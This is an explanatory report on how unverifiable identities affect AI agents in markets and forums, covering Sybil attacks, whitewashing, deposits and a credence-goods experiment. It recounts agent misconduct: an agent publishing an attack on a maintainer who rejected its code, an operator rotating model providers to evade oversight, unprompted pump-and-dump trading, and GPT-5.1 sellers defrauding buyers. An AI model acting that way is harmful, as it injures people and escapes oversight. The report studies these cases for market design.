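# How AI agents behave in markets and forums when their identities cannot be verified

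## What it means for an agent's identity to be unverifiable

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions, such as posting, buying or running code, over many steps. Agents now choose and pay for online services during a task, often without a person checking each purchase. Each agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation that could be held responsible for what it does, but the other side of a deal sees only an account, which may be a name, a cryptographic key or a payment address. Some accounts are easier to trace to a principal than others. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes several payment schemes for agents. One of them, Mastercard's, reached Australia in January 2026 and runs on bank cards, so a bank knows whose agent is shopping. If someone runs an agent at home and funds it from an anonymous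 cryptocurrency wallet, there is no bank that can identify the principal.

Take a purchasing agent that needs a contract translated. In a public directory it finds an account, D, that offers the job for a few cents and has an excellent rating. Three more accounts, A, B and C, report that D served them well. Before the buyer hands over the contract, it would help to know three things:

- Is D the same account that earned the rating, and will D still be around if the work turns out badly? This is a matter of persistence: how hard it is to drop an account and its record and return under a new one.
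- Are A, B and C different parties from D? This is uniqueness, the assurance that two accounts do not belong to the same principal.
- Who answers for D if it keeps the money or leaks the contract? This is binding, a checkable link from an account to its principal.

A market can answer one of these well and leave the others wide open, and a different abuse follows in each case.

### Dropping a bad record

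Part of the persistence problem is easy to solve. D can sign its messages with a private key, and anyone who kept the matching public key can check that the same key produced them. Douceur pointed out in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a hash of a public key (a short code computed from it) makes an identifier that lasts from one exchange to the next and that nobody else can forge. An account identified this way is a pseudonym, which others can recognise again but cannot tie to a principal.

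D can use a signature to prove that it is an old acquaintance, but a newcomer cannot prove that it is not an old acquaintance with a new key. So D can take payment for a botched translation, discard its key and return the same afternoon as E, with no bad record. *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2004) uses the term "whitewashers" for users who drop an account with a bad record and start again under a new one. As Feldman and Chuang observed in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, whitewashing undermines any scheme of reward and punishment, because the punishment falls on an account that its owner has already left.

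A fresh key costs almost nothing, but starting over also means losing D's reputation, the record of past conduct that others use to decide whether to deal with it. That reputation was bringing in work. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, distinguish the level of a reputation from its maturity, the amount of evidence behind the score. E may reach a perfect rating after five jobs, but buyers will probably send more work to a rival that has completed five thousand. Persistence is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on how much the old record was worth and how quickly the market lets a newcomer catch up. A market operator has some control over both.

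### One party behind many accounts

The three good reports on D are useful to the buyer only if A, B and C are separate parties. If D's owner runs all four accounts, the buyer is reading one party's praise of itself. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party runs many accounts that pass for independent parties. Reid and colleagues describe a similar example, in which the rating system treats the number of endorsers as a sign of trust and cannot detect that they all trace back to one agent. Even a record of real payments doesn't prove that the parties are separate. *Anduin* (2026), a proposal for rating sellers by their payment histories, points out that a seller can fund its own wallets and pay itself in a loop to climb the rankings.

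Douceur introduced the term "Sybil attack", which Brian Zill had suggested, in a 2002 paper on networks of computers that store files or run calculations for one another. Such a network spreads copies over several machines to limit the harm one hostile machine can do, but this protection fails if those machines are actually one machine using several names. Douceur noted that earlier research had mostly dealt with whether identities persist over time and whether they can be forged, and had neglected whether different identities belong to different entities.

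He argues that when no trusted authority vouches for two strangers, a participant can directly test whether they are distinct only by demanding something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard computing puzzles at once. If the test is easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, a party with ρ times that participant's resources can pass it ρ times. For example, if a cheap laptop can solve the puzzle within the time limit, someone with the computing power of a thousand such laptops can get a thousand accounts. The participant must also test everyone at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can solve the puzzle for one account, then reuse the same machine for the next, without limit.

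Vouching does not solve the problem either. Suppose the system admits any newcomer for whom q existing members vouch. An attacker who gets q accounts past the test can use them to vouch for any number of invented accounts. Even an attacker with the resources for only one account can create many if the honest members run their tests at different times. With 300 honest members and a threshold of three, the attacker can pass the test for three members under one name, then for the next three under another, and so on until it has 100 accounts.

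Douceur concluded that without a central authority a Sybil attack is always possible, except under assumptions that no large system meets. A system may rely on such an authority without anyone recognizing it as one. The storage system CFS identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organization that assigns them. An unrelated proposal to add a privacy feature to those addresses would have removed much of CFS's protection against Sybil attacks. A market that requires a phone number at registration similarly relies on phone companies.

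The result rules out only certainty. A market operator can still make extra accounts harder to create, and *Anduin* treats this as straightforward wherever the market can change its rules to require deposits, computing work or credentials. Running many accounts is also not in itself an abuse. Security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a forum for agents, but that ratio alone does not show how many of the accounts were posing as independent.

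### Nobody to answer, or the wrong name

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes the strict form of binding, in which a market admits an agent only after linking its cryptographic identifier to its owner's verified legal identity. The same requirement would apply to any agents that the admitted agent creates. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call this kind of link "thin" identity and compare it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers.

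A case from February 2026 shows what can happen when an agent can't be traced to the person running it. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, turned down a code contribution from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human in the loop. The agent's account then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. The agent kept working under the same GitHub account, where anyone could read its history. But as Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, nobody had claimed the agent and there was no way to trace who ran it, so he could do little more than ask for it to be shut down. The operator later came forward anonymously, after leaving the agent running for six days.

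Binding an agent to a principal has limits. The principal may be bankrupt, abroad or dead, as Arbel and colleagues point out, and a credential can establish who a seller is but not whether the seller can translate a contract. But when other agents can see the binding, it also helps with the other two questions. A rating system can discard endorsements that all trace back to one principal, and a banned principal will find it harder to return.

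A fourth abuse is impersonation, or posing as a particular other person or agent. The buyer does get an answer to its questions, but the answer is false. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household's agents breaking into neighbouring networks in 2030. The logs contain a record of something that identified itself as a specific build of Claude, Anthropic's model, and no one admits responsibility. They argue that it would be naive to conclude from the name that Anthropic had instructed it. Signatures protect a buyer who already has the real seller's key, but they do much less for one who is meeting a familiar name for the first time and has to trust someone else about which key belongs to it.

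Requiring a legal name from every agent would close many of these gaps but reduce privacy. In an example from *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), anyone able to link an agent's requests to its user might learn about a medical condition and a secret job interview from a single flight search. Dissent would also become riskier. *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies* describes how, in disputes over Google Plus and Facebook, real-name rules fell hardest on marginalised people and those with reason to fear for their safety. Honest newcomers without identity documents would find it harder to join, although newcomers also face a burden where pseudonyms are easy to obtain, because they must "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment (Friedman and Resnick, 1999, *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*).

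### What changes when an agent holds the account

All four abuses are older than AI agents. Online shops have long dealt with hired teams who write fake reviews. Such schemes are limited partly by labour, since someone has to open the accounts, keep them active and make them sound like different people. Gatta and colleagues observe that software can now create, run and coordinate the accounts. One commercial model, Kimi K2.5, can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a single task.

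The agent behind an account can change overnight. A human seller with a ten-year record is probably still roughly the person who earned it. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, in The Decoder, also reports the rotation. The agent could also edit the text file that defined its personality, and the operator says nobody knows when the line "Don't stand down" was added. An agent's record is evidence about a particular mix of model, instructions and principal, and any of the three can change while the key stays the same. Engineers who write internet standards have run into a related confusion. Flanagan, reporting from one of their recent meetings, writes that when they discuss identity they have sometimes blurred the line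 between a program and a single running copy of that program. The distinction matters once an agent creates a sub-agent and sends it to deal with a service.

Uniqueness also becomes less clear. Ten reviewers from ten companies count as ten principals, so they pass the test defined above. But if all ten run on the same model, they may make the same mistake about the same seller. Reid and colleagues warn that in open environments no one deploying an agent can see how widely others share its model. The reverse also happens when one principal runs agents on several models that write and act quite differently. An operator who looks for fake accounts by comparing behaviour can therefore flag separate owners who share a model and miss a single owner who uses several.

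### The principal's incentive and the model's disposition

When an agent cheats, the cause may lie with its principal, its model, or both. The principal has an incentive, since it can gain money by cheating but may lose a record, a deposit or a legal position. Gatta and colleagues model an agent that weighs the future value of its reputation against what it could gain by cheating today. That is a sensible description of the person who collects the revenue, but a poor one of a language model, which loses no money when a market bans its account. The language model instead has a disposition, a tendency to act in certain ways that comes from its training and instructions.

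A model may not act as its principal wants. It may refuse to write fake reviews for a greedy principal, or cheat even when its principal is scrupulous. Arbel and colleagues cite trading agents that arrived at pump-and-dump schemes (driving up a price in order to sell at the top) though nobody had asked for them. Principals and models therefore call for different evidence. Studying principals means looking at costs, gains and penalties, and at how account holders respond when these change. Studying models requires experiments that hold the task fixed and vary whether anyone can recognise the agent afterwards.

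Observing a live agent seldom shows whether it acted on its own, followed its operator's wishes, or was a human posing as an AI. One example is MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Shambaugh. In a follow-up post, which the AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces under the title *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. He thought the agent had probably acted alone because it was active for 59 hours without a break and published long posts too quickly for a person to have written them. But the operator was anonymous, released no logs, and could have invented the whole explanation. Shambaugh thought the distinction made little difference, which seems right for the person under attack, but it matters more to whoever runs the site.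 The threat of losing a deposit may stop an operator who orders attacks, and may push a careless one to supervise. But if the model tends to retaliate, even a careful operator may not catch it in time, and the remedy has to include changing the model or its instructions.

Arbel and colleagues argue that penalties could work on AI agents directly. Agents pursue goals and adapt to obstacles, so a sanction that blocks the goal should change what they do, much as the law punishes a violent employee directly instead of relying only on the employer. In a simulation they built, language models adjust their behaviour as the legal payoffs shift. This is some evidence that models respond to consequences they know about, but little evidence that an account ban would deter them, because the next account may run a fresh copy of the model with no record of the ban. Their argument also requires the sanction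 to reach the whole set of copies that share a goal, and they compare a misdirected penalty to punishing one identical twin for what the other did. When accounts are unverifiable, outsiders can't tell which ones belong to that set. For now, a ban or a lost deposit mostly has to work by influencing the principal, if it works at all.

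## Working out whether breaking the rules pays

A ban or a lost deposit will influence a principal only if the loss exceeds the gain from cheating. Economists were making this comparison well before AI agents became a concern. In their classic paper on cheap pseudonyms, published in final form in 2001, Friedman and Resnick asked how much cooperation a community can sustain when anyone can drop a name and take another for free.

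### Why newcomers end up paying

The model is a repeated game. In each round the system pairs players at random, and each player either cooperates or defects without seeing the other's choice. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After every round a fraction α of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives, so a player stays for 1/α rounds on average. Everyone can look up the past moves made under a name, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from an old player with a new name.

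If names are permanent, a mild convention is enough to deter cheating. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the convention in the last round, and defect against everyone else. A cheat gains 1 now but can expect to lose 2 in the next round. If players can change names freely, a cheat can avoid that loss by returning under a new name (whitewashing), and the convention no longer deters cheating.

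The community could instead threaten collective punishment, with everyone defecting permanently if anyone defects. In theory, this works even when new names are free. But people hit the wrong key or lose their connection, and a few enjoy causing damage, so eventually someone defects and cooperation ends for everyone. Forgiving a defection after a few rounds doesn't help in a large community, because someone defects in nearly every round.

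Players can sustain cooperation by treating newcomers worse than veterans. Veterans in good standing cooperate with one another, but when a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer has to cooperate while the veteran defects in some rounds. If a tenth of the players leave each round and mistakes are rare, veterans need to defect against newcomers in about 58% of rounds. Anyone who cheats and takes a new name goes through this treatment again, and the loss is just enough to cancel the gain from cheating. The defections reduce earnings by a fraction α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would earn, where α is the share of players who leave each round. In this case the reduction is about 5%.

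Real communities impose dues on newcomers in various ways. New sellers on eBay accept lower prices. When people trade cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation mails their card first and hopes the other will send theirs. On forums, newcomers may face suspicion. Friedman and Resnick recount a newspaper report about an online group for parents of premature babies, in which a supposed 15-year-old called Kim turned out to be a fraud. Members then agreed to let a coordinator check that they were parents of premature babies, and the atmosphere put some newcomers off.

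Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large community where new names are free and mistakes happen, no convention can do significantly better than punishing newcomers, though this seems unfair to those who have done nothing wrong. The proof covers cases where fewer than 30% of players leave per round. Cheating gains 1, so a veteran's prospects must on average beat a newcomer's by at least 1, or players will cheat and return under new names. Someone has to lose out to create this gap. The least wasteful way is for a veteran to defect against a newcomer, because part of the newcomer's loss goes to the veteran. The newcomer gets −1 instead of 1 and the veteran gets 2 instead of 1, which opens a gap of 3 and reduces their combined payoff by only 1. Slow-start schemes, in which newcomers play for low stakes among themselves until they have a record, waste more because the newcomers' loss benefits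 nobody.

### Fees, bonds and irreplaceable names

Friedman and Resnick propose two remedies. The first is an entry fee for each new name, so newcomers pay their dues in money. If the operator shares the fees among existing players, the average player gets back what they paid. But some people will stay just to collect, and short-term visitors will lose out. If the operator keeps the money, the fee shuts people out.

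An entry fee works less well the more players differ in how much money matters to them. In one example, players stay for ten rounds on average, and money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. Cheating gains 1, so the fee must be at least 100 to deter a rich player from cheating and paying again to re-enter. A poor player can expect to earn only 10 by cooperating throughout, so will stay away. An agent market open to both hobbyists and large companies would face much the same problem.

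A bond is easier on honest players than a fee, because they get it back. Friedman and Resnick mention bonds in a footnote but prefer fees, because a bond requires a central authority to decide who misbehaved.

Friedman and Resnick's second remedy is to give each person a single pseudonym for each "arena", such as an auction site or a family of support groups, and never let them replace it. An intermediary checks who the applicant is but doesn't learn which pseudonym it has certified. They explain the cryptography by analogy. The applicant seals a letter containing the new pseudonym in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks the signature, confirms that this person has not applied before, and signs the outside too. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which the applicant can later show to other players.

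Players can still use ordinary replaceable names, but others defect against anyone who does, so choosing one signals that a player may want to disappear. Players then cooperate as well as they would under real names, and nobody pays a fee. However, an intermediary could guess who is behind a new name by comparing when it first appeared with when a certificate was issued, and a cheat could borrow other people's identities to get extra certificates. Making one name cover more activities makes a bad record harder to escape, but also links activities that people would rather keep apart. Someone must also verify every applicant once, which many agent markets don't do.

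### One round of cheating

In Friedman and Resnick's game, every player can steal the same amount in every round. In a market, a seller with a good record gets bigger jobs and can therefore steal more. Gatta and colleagues build their model around this.

In the model, an account's reputation level, F, and its maturity, M (how much evidence is behind the ratings), each range from 0 to 1. Together they determine the volume, v(F, M), which is the value customers entrust to the account in a round. Volume rises with both F and M and is zero if either is zero. The same increase in F also adds more volume when M is higher.

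In each round the account's owner either works honestly or cheats once. The payoffs are:

- Honest profit = f·v − a·κS·v − c(q)
- Gain from cheating = (θ − κS)·v − κR

An honest seller earns a share f of the volume as a fee, while a cheat can take a share θ. κS is the deposit, as a share of volume, that the cheat forfeits. The letter a stands for the cost per round of tying up a unit of money in the deposit, such as lost interest. κR is the fixed cost of getting back into business after cheating. The quality of the work is q, from 0 to 1, and c(q) is what that quality costs the seller. Good work doesn't bring in more money this round, but it improves the ratings, which raises F later.

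Subtracting the first payoff from the second shows how much better cheating is than honesty in a single round:

[θ − f − κS·(1 − a)]·v − κR + c(q)

For example, a seller of translations could keep 80% of the volume by cheating (θ = 0.8) or earn 10% honestly (f = 0.1). Getting back into business costs 20, there is no deposit, and quality costs are small enough to ignore. The expression becomes 0.7·v − 20. Cheating would leave the seller 6 worse off at a volume of 20 and 50 better off at a volume of 100. The seller breaks even at a volume of about 29.

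One simple defence is therefore to limit how much an account can handle. A rating alone does not do this. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorising payments in open agent markets, points out that a buying agent that decides payments directly from a global rating may put any amount at risk. A cap of 28 per account would remove the one-round gain here, as long as a new account actually costs 20.

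The other defence is a deposit. If tied-up money costs 5% per round (a = 0.05), the deposit that removes the gain from breaking the rules at a volume of 100 is about 53% of the volume, which is a lot for a seller who earns 10%.

### Adding the future

Cheating also loses the owner of an account future business, so Gatta and colleagues add a discount factor β, which is what a unit of profit in the next round is worth today. An account is then worth as much as the better of its owner's two options. The owner can take the honest profit now and keep an account whose record includes one more round of good work, or take the gain from cheating and keep whatever record is left. They call the difference in value between the two options the temptation.

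Solving this in full takes a computer, but a simplified calculation shows how the answer depends on the time a seller needs to rebuild a record. The calculation is this report's own illustration, not a result from their paper. Suppose β is 0.95 and the translator's volume stays at 100. Honest work earns 10 a round, which is worth 200 in total. Cheating once brings in 60 after the cost of re-entry, then nothing while the seller rebuilds a record, then 10 a round again. That is worth about 207 if rebuilding takes five rounds, which is more than honest work, and 199.7 if it takes six, which is slightly less.

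The tipping point makes sense because the 60 equals six rounds of honest income, and cheating costs the seller this round's fee plus the fees for every round spent rebuilding. If it pays to cheat once, it pays to cheat again whenever the seller's record recovers. If rebuilding takes five rounds, a seller who repeats this forever makes about 226.

Starting from the case where cheating pays, an operator could remove the gain in several ways:

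| Change to the market | Value of honesty | Value of cheating once | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (five rounds to rebuild) | 200 | 207.0 | Cheated buyers |
| Six rounds to rebuild | 200 | 199.7 | Honest newcomers, who wait longer for work |
| Deposit of 10% of volume | 190 | 189.7 | Honest sellers, whose money is tied up |
| Re-entry cost of 28 instead of 20 | 200 | 199.0 | Honest newcomers, if every new account pays it |
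| Volume capped at 70 | 140 | 138.9 | Successful sellers and buyers with large jobs |

A deposit of 10% is now enough, compared with 53% in the one-round calculation, because most of the deterrence comes from the fear of losing future business. The margins in the table are thin, though, and a sensible operator would want wider ones.

### When a good reputation tempts

A better reputation lets its owner steal more by cheating, but it also gives the owner more to lose. Gatta and colleagues show exactly which effect is larger in the extreme case where records hardly change from round to round, so a cheat who starts again never rebuilds a good reputation. Without a deposit, the cheat takes θ·v once and gives up future fees worth f·v/(1 − β). If θ is larger than f/(1 − β), each improvement in reputation makes cheating more attractive.

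For the translator, θ is 0.8 and f/(1 − β) is 2, so a better reputation makes cheating less attractive. If β were 0.85, the second number would fall to about 0.67 and a better reputation would make cheating more attractive. In the model, β depends on how often customers arrive, so a seller with few customers is more dangerous, other things equal, than one with a steady flow. The condition shows only whether temptation rises or falls as reputation improves, and a seller whose temptation is rising can still be better off honest.

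Gatta and colleagues find that cheating is more attractive when the owner can keep the damaged account than when the market forces a fresh start, provided that the damaged record is still better than a blank one. This is a little surprising given how much trouble whitewashing causes. In their numerical example, volume is the square root of the product of F and M. If one bad rating lowers F by a tenth, an account with a long record loses only about 5% of its volume. A new account starts with F and M at 0.01 each, so it gets 1% of the maximum volume.

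Closing a cheat's account can therefore be a punishment even if a new key is free. But the punishment is only as severe as the disadvantages of being a newcomer, because an owner will abandon an account that is worth less than a new one. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, sets a design rule that a fresh identity should be worth less than a damaged one. The system Prost specifies, but has not built, puts newcomers on probation and asks existing members to stake something on the people they vouch for. This discourages owners from abandoning bad records, but it also disadvantages honest newcomers, as Friedman and Resnick would predict.

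Keeping a deposit forever costs a seller a/(1 − β) times its size. If a is greater than 1 − β, holding the deposit costs more than losing it would, and a larger deposit can make a high-volume seller more tempted to cheat. Gatta and colleagues show that, in the same extreme case of slow-moving records, this effect never leads an honest account to cheat as long as honest work remains profitable after paying for the deposit. They suggest reducing the cost by paying interest on deposits or accepting deposits in assets that have few other uses.

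They also solved the full model numerically, mostly with θ at 0.7 and f at 0.06, and measured the share of all combinations of F and M in which cheating is the best choice. Larger deposits, more patient owners and forcing cheats to start again generally shrank that share. When records changed very slowly and β was 0.9, the temptation to cheat rose with reputation if there was no deposit. Raising the deposit, up to 30% of volume, reversed this and eventually left no combination in which cheating paid. When records changed faster, the simple condition became unreliable, and temptation could rise with reputation in one range and fall in another.

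A deposit that prevents cheating can still make the service worse. The model predicts that owners who stay honest put in less effort when deposits are larger, because extra business is worth less when it ties up more money. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating. They also predict that effort rises with maturity but falls as the rating improves, since a seller with an excellent score has little left to gain.

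### What a good name earns

To use any of this, an operator needs to know how much business an established name brings in. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured this with a randomised experiment in *The value of reputation on eBay*. One of them, John Swanson, was a dealer in vintage postcards with a net feedback score above 2,000. Over twelve weeks he listed 198 matched pairs of postcard lots, with one lot in each pair randomly assigned to his established name and the other to one of seven new names he had created. The descriptions contained the same information, and he gave every buyer the same service.

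Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established name, and 63% of its lots sold, compared with 56% for the new names. The 8.1% figure is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1% to 19%. Some of the difference may also come from the loyalty of past customers, who made up a larger share of the bidders on the established name's lots.

The premium on a typical lot, which sold for about $15, was roughly $1.20. A seller who took the money and sent nothing would gain as much as the premium on a dozen sales. Whether cheating pays depends on how many times a seller can cheat before losing a good reputation and how long it takes to build another. Resnick and colleagues say they could not estimate either. The translator's case depends on the same two unknowns.

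In a second experiment, the team bought from some of the new names and complained, giving each one or two negative ratings. Over 35 further pairs, the ratings made no measurable difference to what buyers would pay, although a sample that small could easily miss a modest effect. The team's best guess is that buyers never saw the complaints. At the time, eBay's listing page showed only the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, and few people clicked through to the details.

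A first bad rating seems to matter more for sellers who are already doing well. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) tracked eBay sellers and found that weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8% after the first negative rating. Further negative ratings then arrived 25% faster. An earlier version of the paper explains this with a model in which sellers make less effort once their reputation is damaged. This is hard to reconcile with Gatta and colleagues' prediction that a lower rating should make an honest seller try harder, and the eBay data fit the older model better.

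Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before they left. The sellers may have been exploiting their reputations before leaving, or they may have been failing and given up. The data are observational, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

eBay is a fairly tame setting, because it pursues fraud and its users can go to court. Darknet markets, where sellers use pseudonyms and no court will enforce a contract, are closer to a market of untraceable agents. *Dealing with uncertainty* estimates that being a highly reputable seller there was worth about $1,650 a week in extra revenue. It also finds that reputations carried over only partly when sellers moved to another platform, which makes leaving more expensive than the price of a new key would suggest.

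### Where the arithmetic fails

In Gatta and colleagues' model, a cheater always pays the penalty, but real buyers may not notice a bad translation for months, if ever. Suppose the market catches the translator only half the time, and a cheater who escapes keeps both the deposit and the account. In the one-round calculation, the deposit needed to remove the gain from cheating at a volume of 100 then rises from 53% to about 133% of the volume. Few honest sellers would deposit more than the job is worth. The market may also punish the wrong people, and honest sellers will count that risk as a cost of doing business. Deposits, like other bonds, work only if someone can judge accurately who cheated.

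The model also treats ratings as a response to the quality of the work. An owner who can write their own ratings doesn't need to do good work, and can rebuild a reputation faster than the operator expects. An owner can also build up a second account while the first is still trading, and switch to it as soon as the first is ruined. Rebuilding then takes no time, and the deposit needed in the example rises from 10% back to 53%. Gatta and colleagues leave fake ratings and strategic raters to future work. This is a serious gap for markets that use open registries such as ERC-8004, which is one of their main examples.

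Finally, all these calculations apply to someone who wants money and can work out whether breaking the rules pays. Friedman and Resnick allowed for a few malicious players who like to see others suffer. A deposit sized to remove the profit may not stop them, and on a forum there may be no profit to remove. The calculations also cover only the principal's incentive, and the model may be inclined to do the opposite.

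## Testing how agents sell when buyers cannot recognise them again

A tester can find out what a model is inclined to do by holding the profits from cheating fixed and changing only whether customers can recognise the seller next time. Erlei and Meub (2026) did this in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, using agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They took their market design from *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011), an experiment with 936 students that provides a human benchmark for most of their results.

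### A market for repairs

Credence goods are services where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. A driver who hears a strange noise has to trust the garage about which part to replace, and may never learn whether the old part was fine.

Each market has four sellers and four buyers and lasts 16 rounds. In every round each buyer has a problem, equally likely to be big or small, and only the sellers can tell which. The small treatment costs a seller $2 and fixes only small problems, while the big treatment costs $6 and fixes both. A buyer gains $10 only if the problem is fixed, but pays either way. Sellers post a price between $1 and $11 for each treatment, and then each buyer either picks a seller or stays out of the market and receives $1.60.

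A seller can cheat in three ways:

- Undertreatment: giving the small treatment for a big problem.
- Overtreatment: giving the big treatment for a small problem.
- Overcharging: giving the small treatment and billing for the big one.

Buyers discover undertreatment because they still have the problem, but a buyer who paid the higher price and got a working car can't detect overcharging without knowing which treatment the seller used.

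In half of the markets, the sellers' labels had no numbers and were shuffled at random every round, so a cheated buyer could not avoid that seller later. In the other half, the sellers were labelled Player A1 to Player A4 throughout, and each buyer had a record of its own dealings with them. Buyers could not see how a seller had treated anyone else or warn one another.

Fixed labels persist better than cryptographic keys, because no seller could drop its label and take a new one. But nobody verified anything about the sellers, and the labels did not link them to a principal. The experiment therefore tests whether it helps to be recognisable, but not whether having a verified identity would help.

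Erlei and Meub also varied one sentence in the sellers' instructions. They told some sellers to maximise their own payoff, some to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, and some to maximise the combined payoff of both. They gave the rest no goal. They ran 15 markets for each combination of goal and labels.

Standard theory predicts that selfish sellers will always give the small treatment and charge for the big one. Buyers then get their problem fixed half the time and earn $5 on average, minus the higher price, so buying is better than staying out of the market only if that price is $3 or less. Labels shouldn't change this, because everyone knows when the game ends. A seller has no reason to be honest in round 16, so buyers have no reason to reward honesty in round 15, and so on back to the start. But Dulleck and colleagues point out that when buyers can choose among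 recognisable sellers, some sellers could instead charge $5 and treat most buyers properly in the first nine rounds, because buyers can reward good service by coming back at no cost to themselves.

### What fixed labels changed

The table gives the rate of each fraud in completed sales, first with shuffled labels and then with fixed ones. Each rate is a share of the cases in which that fraud was possible.

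| Sellers | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Overtreatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 99.8% → 86.7% | 61.5% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% → 100% | 99.4% → 95.4% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 1.7% → 4.6% | 3.8% → 20.6% | 25.9% → 24.8% |
| GPT-5.1, combined payoff | 6.4% → 3.4% | 7.1% → 7.0% | 8.9% → 31.9% |
| Students | 73% → 64% | 79% → 62% | 8% → 10% |

Sellers given no goal undertreated buyers a little less when buyers could recognise them. Overcharging rose in completed sales, but those sales leave out sellers whom no buyer chose. Erlei and Meub had every seller decide in advance how it would treat each of the four buyers. Across all these decisions, fixed labels that let buyers recognise sellers reduced undertreatment by about six percentage points and overcharging by about two. Sellers told to maximise their own payoff cheated almost every time,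 whether or not buyers could recognise them.

The sentence about goals affected sellers' behaviour far more than the labels did. Telling sellers to care about fairness or the combined payoff removed nearly all undertreatment. Sellers told to care about fairness still gave the big treatment for about a quarter of small problems, which fits Erlei and Meub's suggestion that they were trying to even out the gains. A cheap treatment that works leaves the buyer much better off than the seller.

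The "no stated goal" condition is also less neutral than its name suggests, because the prompt asked the model to act as a participant in an experiment and find a strategy, and reminded it that it had no legal obligation to fix the problem. GPT-5.1 might be more honest in a deployment that didn't frame the job as a game.

When sellers had no stated goal, fixed labels raised the market's total income over 16 rounds from $234 to $322, and buyers received nearly all of the gain. When sellers maximised their own payoff, fixed labels cut buyers' income from $160 to $55, about half of what buyers would have received by staying at home in every round.

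These income figures probably exaggerate what the labels did. The self-interested sellers gave the small treatment every time under both conditions, and buyers paid almost the same average price, $3.95 with shuffled labels and $4.11 with fixed ones. Slightly more buyers took part when labels were fixed, but this can't explain a loss of $105. The number of big problems could explain it, because the small treatment doesn't fix those. The published averages imply that about 31% of the buyers served had a big problem when labels were shuffled and about 52% when they were fixed, although the design sets the chance at 50% in both cases.

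With an even split, the same behaviour and prices would have earned buyers about $79 with shuffled labels and $67 with fixed ones. The same correction reduces the gain in markets with no stated goal from $88 to about $31. The corrected figures are recalculated from the published averages, whereas Erlei and Meub report the original differences as effects of reputation. The fraud rates are more reliable, and they improved slightly in one case and hardly at all in the other.

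### Why being recognisable did so little

Labels had little effect on the students either. Undertreatment and overcharging were both somewhat lower when buyers could recognise sellers, but neither difference was statistically significant. The only clear effect was that more buyers took part, 85% compared with 73%.

Human sellers did differ from one another, though. In a version where students could neither choose nor recognise their seller, more than a quarter of the sellers gave every buyer the right treatment for all 16 rounds, while a similar share always gave the small treatment. The four GPT-5.1 sellers in a market shared the same model and instructions, and their fraud rates were mostly close to 0% or 100%. Recognising a cheat helps a buyer who can go to an honest seller instead, but not when all four sellers cheat.

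Almost none of the AI buyers bought in the first round, when prices were high. Prices then fell, and from about the fourth round nearly all of them bought. They mostly chose the cheapest seller, so a seller with any customers typically had about three of the four buyers, compared with 1.5 among the students. At $4.11, buying from a seller who always undertreats earns a buyer about 90 cents on average, less than the $1.60 for staying at home. Erlei and Meub conclude that the buyers looked at how low the prices were and ignored the incentives those prices gave sellers.

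The students reacted more strongly to being cheated. In the version without choice or recognition, 57% of buyers traded again in the round after a proper treatment, but only 32% after undertreatment. Student buyers were still not very good at protecting themselves. In the markets with competing sellers, with or without labels, they earned less than they would have by staying out.

Private records also build up slowly. A seller who always gives the small treatment fixes half of all problems, so a buyer who visits twice has a one in four chance of seeing nothing wrong. If all four buyers had visited the same seller and shared their results, a single round would have exposed the cheating 94% of the time. But sharing may not help. Dulleck and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with people in which it made no difference whether buyers saw only their own history with a seller or the seller's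 history with everyone.

Liability, a rule that sellers must fix the problem, did work for both students and agents. Without competition, it raised the share of possible gains that students achieved from 18% to 84%. In a one-round version with GPT-5.1, every buyer took part under liability, whatever goal the sellers had. Sellers still overcharged, but this only moved money from buyers to sellers. The software enforced liability by removing the option to undertreat. In a real market, someone would have to find the seller and make it pay, which requires a deposit or binding the seller to someone who can be held responsible.

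### Showing buyers the seller's goal

Since one sentence in the prompt changed sellers' behaviour so much, it might help to show that sentence to buyers. Erlei (2025) tested this in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, using one-round markets with the same costs and prices. Human sellers could hand their decisions to a language model and choose its goal. Many chose to maximise the combined payoff, although plenty chose to maximise their own. When buyers could see the choice, sellers who chose the combined payoff won customers from those who chose their own payoff and those who didn't use a model, and the market became much more efficient. The efficiency gain disappeared when the choice was hidden.

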